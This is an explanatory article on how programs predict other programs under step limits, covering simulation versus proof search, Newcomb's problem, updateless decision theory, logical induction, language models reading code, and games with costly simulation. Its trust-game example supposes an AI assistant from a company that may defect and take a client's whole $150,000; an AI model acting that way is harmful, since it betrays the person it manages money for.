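# Predicting other programs by simulation under a time limit, and why precomputation can fail

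## Agents as programs with a limited number of steps

Decision theory studies how an agent should act when the outcome depends partly on things it does not control. Often one of those things is another decision-maker. If both are computer programs, the agent can find out what the other will do by running its source code, an option people mostly lack. But running code takes computing time, which is limited for any real program. The other program may also be slow or random, or contain a copy of the agent's own code. Questions about such agents involve both decision theory and the theory of computation, and much of the literature on them consists of posts on the forum LessWrong.

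Suppose an agent is a program that receives its opponent's source code and must answer "C" or "D" within a million operations. Its score depends on both programs' answers. If the opponent finishes after forty thousand operations, the agent can run it to the end and use its answer to choose its own. If the opponent needs three billion, the agent can't finish running it and must infer what it can from the source code, or guess. AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) describes a contest of roughly this kind on the prediction-market site Manifold. Entrants wrote up to three short JavaScript programs each, while a market ran on which program would win. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, remarked that crude checks on the other program's text can be better than nothing when little computation is available.

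### Running a program and proving things about it

A program here is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out. Unless it has a source of random numbers, the same program with the same input always gives the same output. A step is one elementary operation, such as reading a symbol or adding two digits. Machines differ in what they do in one step, so a step count is meaningful only for a specified machine. The budget is the number of steps a program may use before it must act.

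Simulating an opponent means running its code step by step to learn its output. This takes extra steps because the simulating program must look up each of the opponent's instructions, carry it out and keep a record of the opponent's memory. If simulating each of the opponent's steps takes ten steps, a budget of a million steps covers only the opponent's first hundred thousand.

There is another way to learn what a program returns. Take this opponent:

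```
def Opponent():
    total = 0
    for i in range(10**12):
        total = total + 2*i
    return "C" if total % 2 == 0 else "D"
```

The loop runs a trillion times, so an agent with a million steps cannot simulate it. But `total` starts at zero, which is even, and each pass adds an even number, so `total` is still even when the loop ends. The loop does end, since it has a fixed number of passes. Therefore the program returns "C". This proof would hardly be longer if the loop ran 10^100 times.

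A program can find such proofs mechanically by working in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, where a machine can check every line of a proof. Proof search lists formal proofs in order of length until one settles the question. If the program in question halts, such a proof always exists, since at worst a complete step-by-step record of the run will serve. But finding it can take far too long. With an alphabet of thirty symbols, there are about 840,000 strings of up to four symbols and another 24 million of exactly five. Even at one step per string, which no checker could manage, a limit of a million steps runs out among the five-symbol strings, and no proof of anything interesting is that short. A person sees the argument about even numbers at a glance, but a blind search would not reach it in the lifetime of the universe. Simulation time grows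 with the opponent's running time, while the time for naive proof search grows exponentially with the length of the shortest proof, so which method is faster depends on the opponent.

Neither method works for every program. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. His proof uses a program that runs the supposed method on itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. Henry Gordon Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial question about what a program does, including whether it returns C. These theorems only rule out methods that work for all programs, and many individual cases are easy. For example, `while True: pass` never halts, and the opponent above does.

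No general method can decide whether a program halts, but an agent can always find out whether it halts within N steps by running it for N steps. This may take a long time, since N = 10^12 takes only thirteen digits to write but a trillion steps to run. Complexity theorists have proved that no method answers all such questions in time polynomial in the length of the question. If the opponent has not finished by step N, the agent learns nothing about what it would have returned at step N + 1.

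### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

Most examples in this field are variations on two old problems. The philosopher Robert Nozick published one of them, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates it with the usual figures. An agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing.

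Causal decision theory values an action by its effects. It recommends two-boxing because the million is already in the box or not, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory values an action by what one should expect on learning that the agent took it. It recommends one-boxing because one-boxers leave with $1 million and two-boxers with $1,000. An agent that could commit before the forecast would also commit to one-boxing, at least where the forecast depends on that commitment.

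When the agent is a program, the predictor can run the agent's code. Cooper and colleagues discuss a consequence that several philosophers have drawn from this, that the agent cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the predictor's copy. If it gives each possibility a probability of one half, even causal reasoning favours one-boxing, by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. One-boxing can also be better when the predictor is imperfect. With an accuracy of 75 percent, one-boxing earns $750,000 on average and two-boxing earns $251,000. The two earn the same at an accuracy of 50.05 percent, so one-boxing would still be the better policy against a predictor that had far too few steps for a full simulation and guessed only slightly better than chance.

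In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs used here, with the agent's first, are:

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability p, the agent expects 3p from cooperating and 4p + 1 from defecting, so defecting is better whatever p is. That reasoning treats p as independent of the agent's choice. Suppose instead that both players run the same deterministic program on the same input. Their moves must then match, the payoffs 5 and 0 cannot occur, and what remains is 3 each or 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, conclude that an agent facing its exact copy should cooperate, while acknowledging that many decision theorists hold defection to be rational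 even there. (Their payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the same order.)

### The agent inside the world program

Both problems are awkward because the agent's decision procedure appears both where the agent acts and inside the predictor or the twin. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed treating the whole situation as a program that calls the agent as a subroutine. The agent then works out how that program would run for each output the agent might return. The proposal grew into updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories in which the agent picks the policy (a rule from observations to actions) that looks best from its standpoint before it has observed anything.

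A year later Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, wrote the idea down as code. Call the world program U and the agent A. Both are deterministic, A has the source code of both, and U returns the agent's payoff. Newcomb's problem, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, becomes:

```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return opaque if A() == 1 else opaque + 1000
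```

The first call to A is the predictor's forecast and the second is the agent's actual choice. U takes no input, so its output is a single fixed number. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) explains that A cannot change this number but still influences it, because the value A returns helps determine it.

Slepnev's agent A searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if A()=a then U()=u". It then returns the a paired with the largest u it found. In Newcomb's problem, "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000" and "if A()=2 then U()=1,000" can both be proved from U's code without examining A's. So A returns 1 and gets the million.

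A commenter suggested to Slepnev the simpler method of replacing every call to A in U with 1, running U, repeating this with 2, and keeping the number that gives the better result. Slepnev admitted that his own method adds little in a world like this one. It helps when the predictor contains A's procedure under another name, rewritten so that the text no longer matches. Substituting a constant for "A()" misses this copy, but Slepnev's method can detect it by proving that the two procedures always return the same value, if the proof search gets that far.

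If the formal system proves only truths, the theorem on which A acts must be correct, and A cannot be misled by a statement that is true only because its premise is false. Suppose A returns 1. Then "A()=2" is false, and since a false premise implies anything in ordinary logic, "If A()=2 then U()=1,000,000,000" is true. But if the search found a proof of this statement, and a billion were the largest value found, A would return 2 and take both boxes. The premise would then be true and U would return $1,000, so the system would have proved a falsehood.

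A misleadingly low value is the greater danger. Suppose an agent stops as soon as it has one theorem for each action, and the first it finds for one-boxing is "if A()=1 then U()=0". It returns 2, which makes the premise false and the theorem true. The proof is valid, but the agent gets $999,000 less than it would have by one-boxing. Such proofs are called spurious. Slepnev's agent avoids this one by going through every proof up to its limit and acting on the largest value it finds. The limit must be high enough to include the theorem that one-boxing yields a million dollars. The order of the search can matter too. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen studied agents that search in a simple order known to them, and found that they can guarantee the best result only with an extra step that guards against spurious proofs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the technical report in MIRI's *New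 report* (2014).

### How long to think

U does not specify where the agent should set the limit. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) called the limit a "magic constant" and removed it by giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that immediately answers whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein need the same device for their version. They defend it by arguing that they want a definition of the best decision, which does not have to be runnable itself but which practical methods can then approximate.

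A theory that assumes unlimited computation can't be used to decide when to stop computing. It ranks actions by their consequences and assumes that the agent already knows every mathematical fact that bears on them, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. Because the theory doesn't count steps, it gives no way to decide whether a program that has used 400,000 of its million steps on an unfinished simulation should continue. The next 100,000 steps might finish the simulation or be wasted, and working out which would also use up steps. Thinking for as long as the limit allows doesn't always bring the agent closer to the ideal answer either. In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent with enough computation to simulate the predictor can end up with less money than one without. Oesterheld (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, raises the more basic objection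 that logical omniscience produces contradictions once the environment can contain a description of the agent, as it can in any game against players who predict the agent.

Economists and computer scientists have tried to account for limits on computation. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes two approaches in game theory. In one, using computation reduces the agent's utility. In the other, computation doesn't affect utility, but the agent can compute only so much, usually because it is modelled as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, consider a game-playing program with a time limit on each move. They define the optimum as the sequence of calculations that leads to the best move among all the sequences that finish in time. The program can't use this definition to find that sequence,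 because comparing the candidates would take more time than the move allows. In practice, whoever writes the program chooses how long it calculates.

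## Running another program under a step limit: what accuracy the computation buys

A programmer who has to set that limit needs to know how much the agent's forecasts improve with more steps. The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test, because against an independent opponent the agent should defect whatever it forecasts. Suppose instead that both programs answer C or D, and that the agent scores 100 points if the answers match and nothing if they differ. Its opponent comes from a large pool of deterministic programs that ignore the agent. (An opponent that reacts to the simulation is a harder problem.) The agent can then work like this:

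```
def Agent(opponent, budget):
    reserve  = 100_000     # steps kept back for choosing
    overhead = 10          # agent's steps per opponent's step
    T = (budget - reserve) // overhead
    finished, output = run(opponent, max_steps=T)
    forecast = output if finished else DEFAULT
    return best_reply(forecast)
```

With a budget of a million steps, T is 90,000. The function `run` carries out the opponent's instructions one at a time and stops after at most T of them. The reserve leaves the agent enough steps to answer after the simulation. In the matching game `best_reply` only copies the forecast, but in a larger game it may have to compare thousands of moves, and the reserve must cover its slowest case.

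### The overhead of interpretation

Ten agent steps per opponent step is a low estimate, because the agent must also decode each instruction and count the steps. Interpreters for languages such as Python often use dozens of machine instructions for a single addition.

On an ordinary computer, the overhead of simulation is roughly a constant factor, however long the opponent runs. On a Turing machine, which has to move along a tape to reach its data, the factor can grow with the length of the run. Hennie and Stearns proved in 1966 that a machine with two tapes can simulate T steps of a machine with any number of tapes in time proportional to T log T. The overhead factor therefore grows slowly, since log T only doubles when T rises from a thousand to a million.

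An agent can avoid most of the overhead if the opponent's code is in the computer's own machine language. It sets a timer to regain control, then runs the code directly on the processor. But the hardware must then stop the opponent from overwriting the agent's memory, and the timer measures time, which corresponds only loosely to steps.

The overhead matters most when the opponent has the same budget as the agent. If the opponent uses all of its million steps, the agent can simulate only the first 90,000. To be sure of finishing every simulation, the agent would need 10,100,000 steps.

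### Accuracy as a function of the step limit

Let F(T) be the share of the pool that finishes within T steps. For these opponents the forecast is certain, since they are deterministic. For the rest the agent falls back on the default, which is right for some share d of them. The accuracy is therefore

A(T) = F(T) + (1 − F(T))·d,

which is the same as d + (1 − d)·F(T). The second form shows that each extra percentage point of finished simulations adds only 1 − d points of accuracy, because the default would have got some of those opponents right anyway.

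Suppose that d is 60 percent, that no program in the pool finishes in under 1,000 steps, and that each fourfold increase in T beyond 1,000 halves the share still running. The share still running after T steps is then √(1,000/T).

| Opponent's steps, T | Finished, F(T) | Accuracy, A(T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 80% |
| 16,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 64,000 | 87.5% | 95% |
| 256,000 | 93.75% | 97.5% |

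The first 4,000 steps of simulation add 20 percentage points of accuracy, while going from 64,000 to 256,000 steps adds 2.5. At the agent's own limit of 90,000 steps, accuracy is about 95.8 percent.

The table keeps d fixed, which is a simplification, because the default applies only to opponents still running at step T, and these may differ from the others. Suppose half of a pool of 1,000 programs return C, and 800 programs finish in time, of which 450 return D. Then 150 of the 200 slow programs return C. An agent that chooses D as its default because most of the finished programs return D will have an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85 percent, while a default of C would give 95 percent. An unfinished simulation can therefore be evidence of what the opponent returns, though not proof. An agent can use that evidence only if someone has already run a sample of slow programs to the end.

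Programs that never halt limit the accuracy, because they keep F(T) below one for every T. The size of this effect depends on the rules of the game. If the rules count a missing answer as D, predicting D by default is correct for every program that never halts.

### When another step costs more than it gains

If unused steps have no value, as in a contest with a fixed limit per move, the agent should use its whole budget. Often, though, saving steps is worthwhile because computing costs money, delay does harm, or the same budget has to cover several opponents. Suppose the agent loses one point for every 10,000 steps it uses. Simulating one step of the opponent takes ten of the agent's steps, so it loses 0.001 points for each simulated step.

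Another simulated step helps only if the opponent finishes on that step and the default would have been wrong. Write h(T) for the probability that an opponent still running at step T finishes on the next one, V for the value of a right forecast over a wrong one, and c for the cost of a simulated step. The next step is worth its cost if

h(T)·(1 − d)·V > c.

In the example pool, the share of opponents still running falls as one over the square root of T, so h(T) is about 1/(2T). With V = 100 and d = 0.6, the expected gain from the next step is 20/T points, which equals the points deducted for that step at T = 20,000. An agent with that cutoff is right 91.1 percent of the time and loses 7.9 points on an average simulation, since most opponents finish long before the cutoff, so it nets 83.1 points. If it stops at 4,000 steps, it nets 77. Continuing to 90,000 improves the forecast but nets only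 77.8, because the extra steps use more points than the added accuracy earns.

A more accurate default lowers the cutoff. If d is 90 percent, the gain from the next step falls to 5/T points and the break-even point falls to 5,000 steps.

Comparing one step's gain with its penalty can make the agent stop too early. No program in the pool finishes during the first thousand steps, so h(T) is zero there and an agent following the rule would never start the simulation. It would score 60 points with the default and miss the 23 it could have gained. The rule is safe only where h(T) falls steadily. Otherwise the agent has to compare total gains and penalties over whole stretches of computation, which requires knowing the shape of F in advance.

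### Forecasts without a full run

A coarse model replaces the opponent with something simpler. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) includes an example in a program that a language model wrote to play the Coin Game. In this game, two players move about a grid, gain a point for collecting a coin of their own colour and lose two when the other player takes it. The program listed its possible moves, worked out how a greedy player would reply to each, and chose the move with the best resulting score. The greedy player takes few steps to simulate, however long the real opponent's code runs. The forecast is right whenever the real opponent would also make the greedy move.

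Some coarse models never give a wrong answer but sometimes give none. For the trillion-pass loop that adds `2*i` to `total`, the agent could record each variable only as "even", "odd" or "unknown" instead of tracking its value. `total` is "even" before and after the first pass, so further passes would not change the record, and one pass is enough to show that the program returns C. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the general theory of such methods, called abstract interpretation, in the 1970s, and compilers and bug-finding tools rely on it. These methods can find some proofs with little computation. If the loop added `i*(i+1)` instead, `total` would still always be even, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. But the agent would have to multiply "unknown" by "unknown", so it would get no answer and return to its default.

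An agent that doesn't know whether simulation or proof search will be quicker can alternate between them, one step each. If the simulation needs 30,000 steps and the proof search three billion, the agent has its answer after 60,000. Alternating never takes more than about twice as long as the faster method alone, but each method gets only half the budget. In the example pool, the simulation would stop at 45,000 steps, and accuracy would drop from 95.8 to 94 percent unless the proof search made up the difference. To do so, it would have to settle about 29 percent of the opponents still running at that point. That is plausible for simple loops, but blind enumeration of proofs would be unlikely to do it.

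One run of a randomised opponent shows only what the program did with one set of random numbers. The agent can instead run it n times with fresh random numbers and use the fraction of runs that return C to estimate the probability of C. If the true probability is p, the typical error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Halving the error therefore takes four times the computation. For p = 0.5, the error is 5 percentage points after 100 runs and 2.5 after 400.

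If the opponent returns C with probability p = 0.7, no forecast of a single move can be right more than 70 percent of the time, even if the agent knows p exactly. An agent that forecasts the move it saw most often is right 58 percent of the time after one run, 61 percent after three and 67 percent after eleven. With 90,000 steps, the agent can run an opponent that takes 8,000 steps per run eleven times, and further runs could add at most another three percentage points. When p is close to one half, the agent needs many more runs to find the likelier move, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference. At p = 0.52, forecasting the less likely move lowers accuracy by only four percentage points.

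### Logical induction

None of these methods determines what probability the agent should give to "this opponent returns C" when the program is deterministic but too slow to run. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes logical omniscience, which means the agent would already know the opponent's output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for such probabilities and an algorithm that meets it.

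Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm runs in steps called days. On each day it assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about what programs return, while a slower process proves theorems and publishes them. Each probability is the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so at a probability of 0.7, traders can buy or sell the share for 70 cents. Each trader follows a strategy that takes time polynomial in n to compute on day n. A trader exploits the market if, judged by what the published theorems leave open, its possible winnings are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for any process that publishes theorems.

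Suppose there is an endless series of opponents, where the code of the nth is quick to write down but takes far longer than n days to run. Suppose also that they all return C, and that this can be proved for each opponent by running it to completion, but not for the series as a whole. If the price of "opponent n returns C" on day n fell below 90 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could buy one such share, wait until the run finished and the share paid a dollar, then buy another. The trader would gain at least ten cents each time and never have more than a dollar at risk, so its profits would grow without limit. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the price on day n must approach one dollar. The inductor therefore comes to predict the outputs well before anyone can compute them.

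A matching result holds for series without a usable pattern. If 70 percent of the opponents return C, and no efficient method can pick out a group in which the share is different, the logical inductor's probability of C on day n approaches 0.7. In the accuracy formula, this gives a default with d = 0.7. For the same reason, the inductor ends up giving about 10 percent to the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7, if those digits are hard to predict. It also learns that some simulations are not worth starting. For a series of programs that never halt, its probability that the nth one halts within f(n) steps goes to zero, for any computable function f, however fast f grows.

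The guarantee covers whole series and holds only in the limit, so it doesn't apply to a single opponent that the agent has to face now. For any margin of error, there is a day N after which the probabilities stay within that margin, but the theorem puts no bound on N. It would still hold if the prices were nonsense for the first trillion days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its computing time inefficiently and has no way to concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. For an agent with a million steps, the result is useful mainly as a description of what good forecasts would look like in the long run.

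### Language models as readers of code

Language models have made practical forecasts from code without running it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested a range of them on 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public library. They gave each model a strategy's source code and tested whether it could predict if the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They found the right answers by playing the matches. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6 percent accuracy on the original code. Its accuracy was 88.0 percent when they removed the comments and disguised the class names, and 84.2 percent when they replaced nearly every name with a random string. The model was therefore largely following the logic of the code rather than just recognising strategies by their names. Step-by-step reasoning helped the weaker models a great deal,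 raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2 to 79.7 percent.

The models did worse on randomised strategies, though part of that error may be unavoidable. A strategy with a 10 percent chance of defecting in each round still cooperates in all ten rounds of a match about 35 percent of the time. If the right answer is based on a single match, even a predictor that understands the strategy perfectly will often be wrong.

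These percentages are not safe to use as values of d in the accuracy formula. A ten-round match takes a computer almost no time, so an agent could simply have run the programs in the test. The test doesn't measure how well the models read programs that run for billions of steps. Reading also takes a lot of computation. A language model with ten billion parameters performs roughly twenty billion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it needs about twenty trillion operations to read a program of a thousand tokens. Simulation takes less computation unless the opponent runs for trillions of steps.

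In the same month, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) published *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, which uses language models as "approximate interpreters" of other agents' code. They worked with code because a neural network agent can't usefully take another network's weights as input. There are millions of weights, and very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Source code is much shorter, and a language model can read it.

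Programmatic Iterated Best Response starts with a program for each of two players. It holds one program fixed, gives its source code to o4-mini and prompts the model to write a program that plays as well as possible against it. The method runs the new program and gives the model any error messages and the record of the games as text, and the model revises its program several times. The players then swap roles. The method returns the pair of programs with the highest joint payoff found at any point.

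Lin and colleagues tested this on three small games in which both players receive the same payoff, and on a foraging task. In one of the small games, the players get 11 each if both choose their first action, but lose 30 each if one chooses the first and the other the second. The programs reached the best joint payoff almost at once in all three small games. In the foraging task, two players on a five-by-five grid had to stand next to a piece of food and load it at the same time. Some runs came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average fluctuated widely and fell in the later stages. The method returned the programs from the sixteenth revision, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not yet stable.

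This is weak evidence that the model can forecast what code will do. The experiment measured joint payoffs, and the model saw how its programs had actually performed, so simulation corrected its reading of the code throughout. The players also had no conflict of interest. In the game with the 30-point penalty, the final programs printed in the paper take very little interpretation, since each consists of a single instruction to play the first action and a comment that the opponent always does the same. The foraging programs are more complicated. They use the other player's last five moves to estimate which piece of food it is heading for, which is again a coarse model.

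### Deciding how long to compute

Whichever method the agent uses, it has to decide when to stop. An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever it is interrupted, and its answers improve with time. Sampling is close to this, while simulating a deterministic opponent is a crude case, since the agent holds its default answer until the run finishes and then has the exact one. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Computational Limits*, gives an example in which the value of the best action found so far rises in jumps while the penalty for waiting grows steadily. The agent does best to act after about 2.5 units of time. If it waits longer than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess.

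Those figures come from a curve that the agent can't see. Suppose the agent pauses after every 1,000 steps to estimate whether the next 1,000 are worthwhile, and each estimate takes 500 steps. Estimates then use a third of its steps. It could first estimate whether each estimate is worth making, but that would also take steps, and the procedure has no rule for when to stop adding estimates.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* sorts standards of rationality by how they treat this problem. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which no real program can do because choosing takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that was best when it started. A chess program of this kind would find the right move but might take 10^50 times too long. Metalevel rationality requires the best sequence of calculations that fits the time limit, as with the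 game-playing program, and the regress arises under this standard.

Russell and Subramanian propose bounded optimality instead. A program is bounded-optimal if it does best in a given environment out of all the programs a given machine can run. The score counts everything the program does, including time spent deciding whether to continue, so the best program includes a check every 1,000 steps if that raises its score and omits it otherwise. The program does not need to contain a justification for its stopping rule. For the example pool, the best program among those that only simulate and fall back on the default would contain the number 20,000 and no reasoning about where it came from. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal programs for some simple kinds of machine, and illustrate this with a model of automated mail sorting.

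Finding the cutoff moves the regress from the agent to its designer, but the designer has to do the work only once. If the designer spends a billion steps finding the cutoff and the agent then plays a million games, that comes to 1,000 steps per game. However, the cutoff fits only the conditions the designer assumed. If the penalty per step became ten times as large, an agent that kept its 20,000-step cutoff would net about 12 points per game, while one that never simulated would get 60. Comparing the gain from each additional step with its penalty would suggest a new cutoff of 2,000, but that nets only 53, so the agent should stop simulating altogether.

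A weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, is less sensitive to such details. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it matches the best program for the original machine on all sufficiently hard problems. Russell and Subramanian construct programs that meet this standard whatever the time constraints turn out to be. A program can cope with an unknown deadline by repeatedly doubling its time limit. For example, if a proof search needs its limit set in advance, the agent can run it for up to 1,000 steps, then 2,000, then 4,000, and so on, keeping the latest result. Once the first search has finished, the longest completed search has always had at least about a quarter of the total time used. A plain simulation doesn't need this schedule because it can continue from where it stopped.

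## Paying to simulate an opponent who expects it

The programs in the example pool behaved the same way regardless of the agent, so the agent only had to weigh better forecasts against the steps needed to make them. But someone writing an opponent may know that agents run simulations, and may choose the program accordingly. The opponent's program then depends on how often the agent is likely to simulate it.

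*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models this by adding one action to an ordinary two-player game. The agent may pay a cost c to simulate the opponent, learn its move, and play the best reply. The opponent knows about this option and its cost, but not whether the agent has used it. When the agent plays a and the opponent plays b, their payoffs are u₁(a, b) and u₂(a, b). If a*(b) is the agent's best reply to b, an agent that simulates gets u₁(a*(b), b) − c, and the opponent gets u₂(a*(b), b).

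The model assumes that the simulation always reveals the opponent's actual move, even if the opponent picks it at random, and that the opponent can't tell a simulation from the real game. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that a real opponent might hand over fake source code or change its program after sharing it.

### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company, Bobble, offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

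| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

Without the third row, Bobble does better by defecting whenever there is any chance that Alice trusts it, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. This is the only possible outcome in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

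If simulation is free, Alice can check every time. Bobble then gets 25 by cooperating and nothing by defecting, so it cooperates, and both players get 25.

Suppose simulating means hiring a programmer for $7,000, so c = 7. In equilibrium, Alice must sometimes simulate and sometimes trust blindly. If she always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would be paying to learn something she already knew. If she always trusted blindly, Bobble would always defect. When she trusts blindly with probability t and simulates otherwise, Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and 150t by defecting. These are equal at t = 1/6, so Alice simulates five times in six.

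Bobble also has to randomize, or Alice would have no reason to. If Bobble defects with probability q, Alice earns an average of 25 − 125q by trusting it blindly and 25 − 25q − 7 by paying for a simulation. The two averages are equal when q is 7 percent. Alice then gets 16.25 on average and Bobble gets 25. Of the 8.75 that Alice misses out on, about 5.8 goes to the programmer. Half of the rest is lost to thefts and half to deals she abandons after catching Bobble.

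The old equilibrium exists alongside this one. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72 percent of the time, a simulation is not worth $7,000 to her, and she walks out without checking. Bobble then gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change.

### How the equilibrium changes with the cost

Repeating the calculation for other costs gives the following, where each row shows the best equilibrium for both players:

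| Cost c | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 5/6 | never | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 5/6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5/6 | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| above 20 | never | at least 20% | 0 | 0 |

Alice simulates equally often whether a simulation costs 1 or 15, because her rate of simulating has to keep Bobble indifferent, and Bobble doesn't pay for the simulation. The cost affects only how often Bobble defects. If defecting earned Bobble 250 instead of 150, Alice would have to simulate nine times in ten.

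Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Every game has a finite list of costs, which they call breakpoints. As c moves between two neighbouring breakpoints, each equilibrium can change so that the agent's strategy stays constant while the opponent's changes linearly. The opponent's payoff therefore stays constant too.

They define the value of information as the agent's average payoff if it knew the opponent's move, minus the best average payoff it can get without knowing. When Bobble defects 7 percent of the time, knowing its move would give Alice 0.93 × 25 = 23.25, compared with 16.25 for blind trust, so the value of information is 7. In any equilibrium where the agent only sometimes simulates, this value equals c. The opponent's behaviour makes the gain from simulating equal to the penalty, whereas an agent facing the example pool compared the penalty with a gain that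 depended only on the pool.

An equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when simulation is allowed if the cost c is at least the value of information in that equilibrium. If neither player randomises, the agent already knows the opponent's move, so the value of information is zero and any non-negative c preserves the equilibrium. The agent is sure to simulate every time only if c is negative, meaning that simulation is subsidised. The opponent then effectively moves first, and the agent sees that move before choosing its own.

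A similar problem arises in economics, in games where a leader moves first and a follower can pay to see the move. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games of this kind, even a small cost of looking removes the leader's whole advantage. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* gives the same result for contests, whatever the size of the cost. A follower who is sure of the leader's move won't pay to look, and a leader who knows this has no reason to stick to that move. Morgan and Vardy also find that the leader's advantage returns if the players are not fully rational, presumably because a leader who makes mistakes gives the follower a reason to look. In the trust game, Bobble's occasional defections likewise keep checking worthwhile.

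### Finding the equilibria

No one knows a fast general method for finding an equilibrium of a two-player game with many actions. The problem is easier if the simulation cost c is positive but below the first breakpoint and the payoffs are generic, which roughly means that they contain no ties or other exact coincidences. Each player then uses at most two actions in equilibrium, and Kovařík and colleagues can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

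The agent's odds of simulating can be calculated by hand. The baseline is the move the opponent would choose if the agent were sure to see it. For each tempting deviation from that move, the ratio is what the opponent gains if the agent doesn't simulate, divided by what it loses if the agent does. In the trust game this is (150 − 25)/(25 − 0) = 5, so Alice simulates at odds of five to one. With more actions, the highest ratio determines the odds.

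Ties can remove this advantage. For any game, Kovařík and colleagues construct a simulation game of similar size that is just as hard to solve. Some games with n actions per player also have at least 2^n breakpoints. It is co-NP-hard even to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every original equilibrium, so probably no fast method can do this for all games.

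### Who wants simulation to be cheap

Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the opponent could commit to a move in advance. They prove that, barring certain ties, making simulation available at a low enough positive cost always adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium without simulation. Simulation helps because it reduces the lack of trust, which is the only obstacle in these games.

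In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the agent can benefit from simulating its opponent. Suppose both players pick a number from 1 to 10, and the agent wins a dollar from the opponent if the numbers match and pays the opponent a dollar if they don't. Without simulation, the agent loses 80 cents a round on average. If it can simulate the opponent for free, it wins a dollar every round.

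More surprisingly, free and voluntary simulation can also hurt the agent. In the commitment game, again with the agent's payoff first, the payoffs are:

| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, L is better for the opponent whatever the agent does, so the agent plays D and gets 2. But if the opponent expects the agent to simulate, it also expects the agent to answer L with D and R with U. L would then give the opponent 1 and R would give it 2, so the opponent plays R and the agent gets only 1. Deciding not to simulate doesn't help the agent if the opponent still plays R, because 1 is the most the agent can get against R. To get 2, the agent would have to convince the opponent beforehand that it won't simulate.

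The equilibrium worth 2 to the agent still exists when simulation is free, but if there is even a small chance that the opponent plays R by mistake, the agent does better to simulate, which makes R the better choice for the opponent. Subsidizing simulation removes this equilibrium. A small cost doesn't help much. At c = 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which the agent simulates half the time and otherwise plays U, the opponent plays L a tenth of the time, and the agent gets 0.9.

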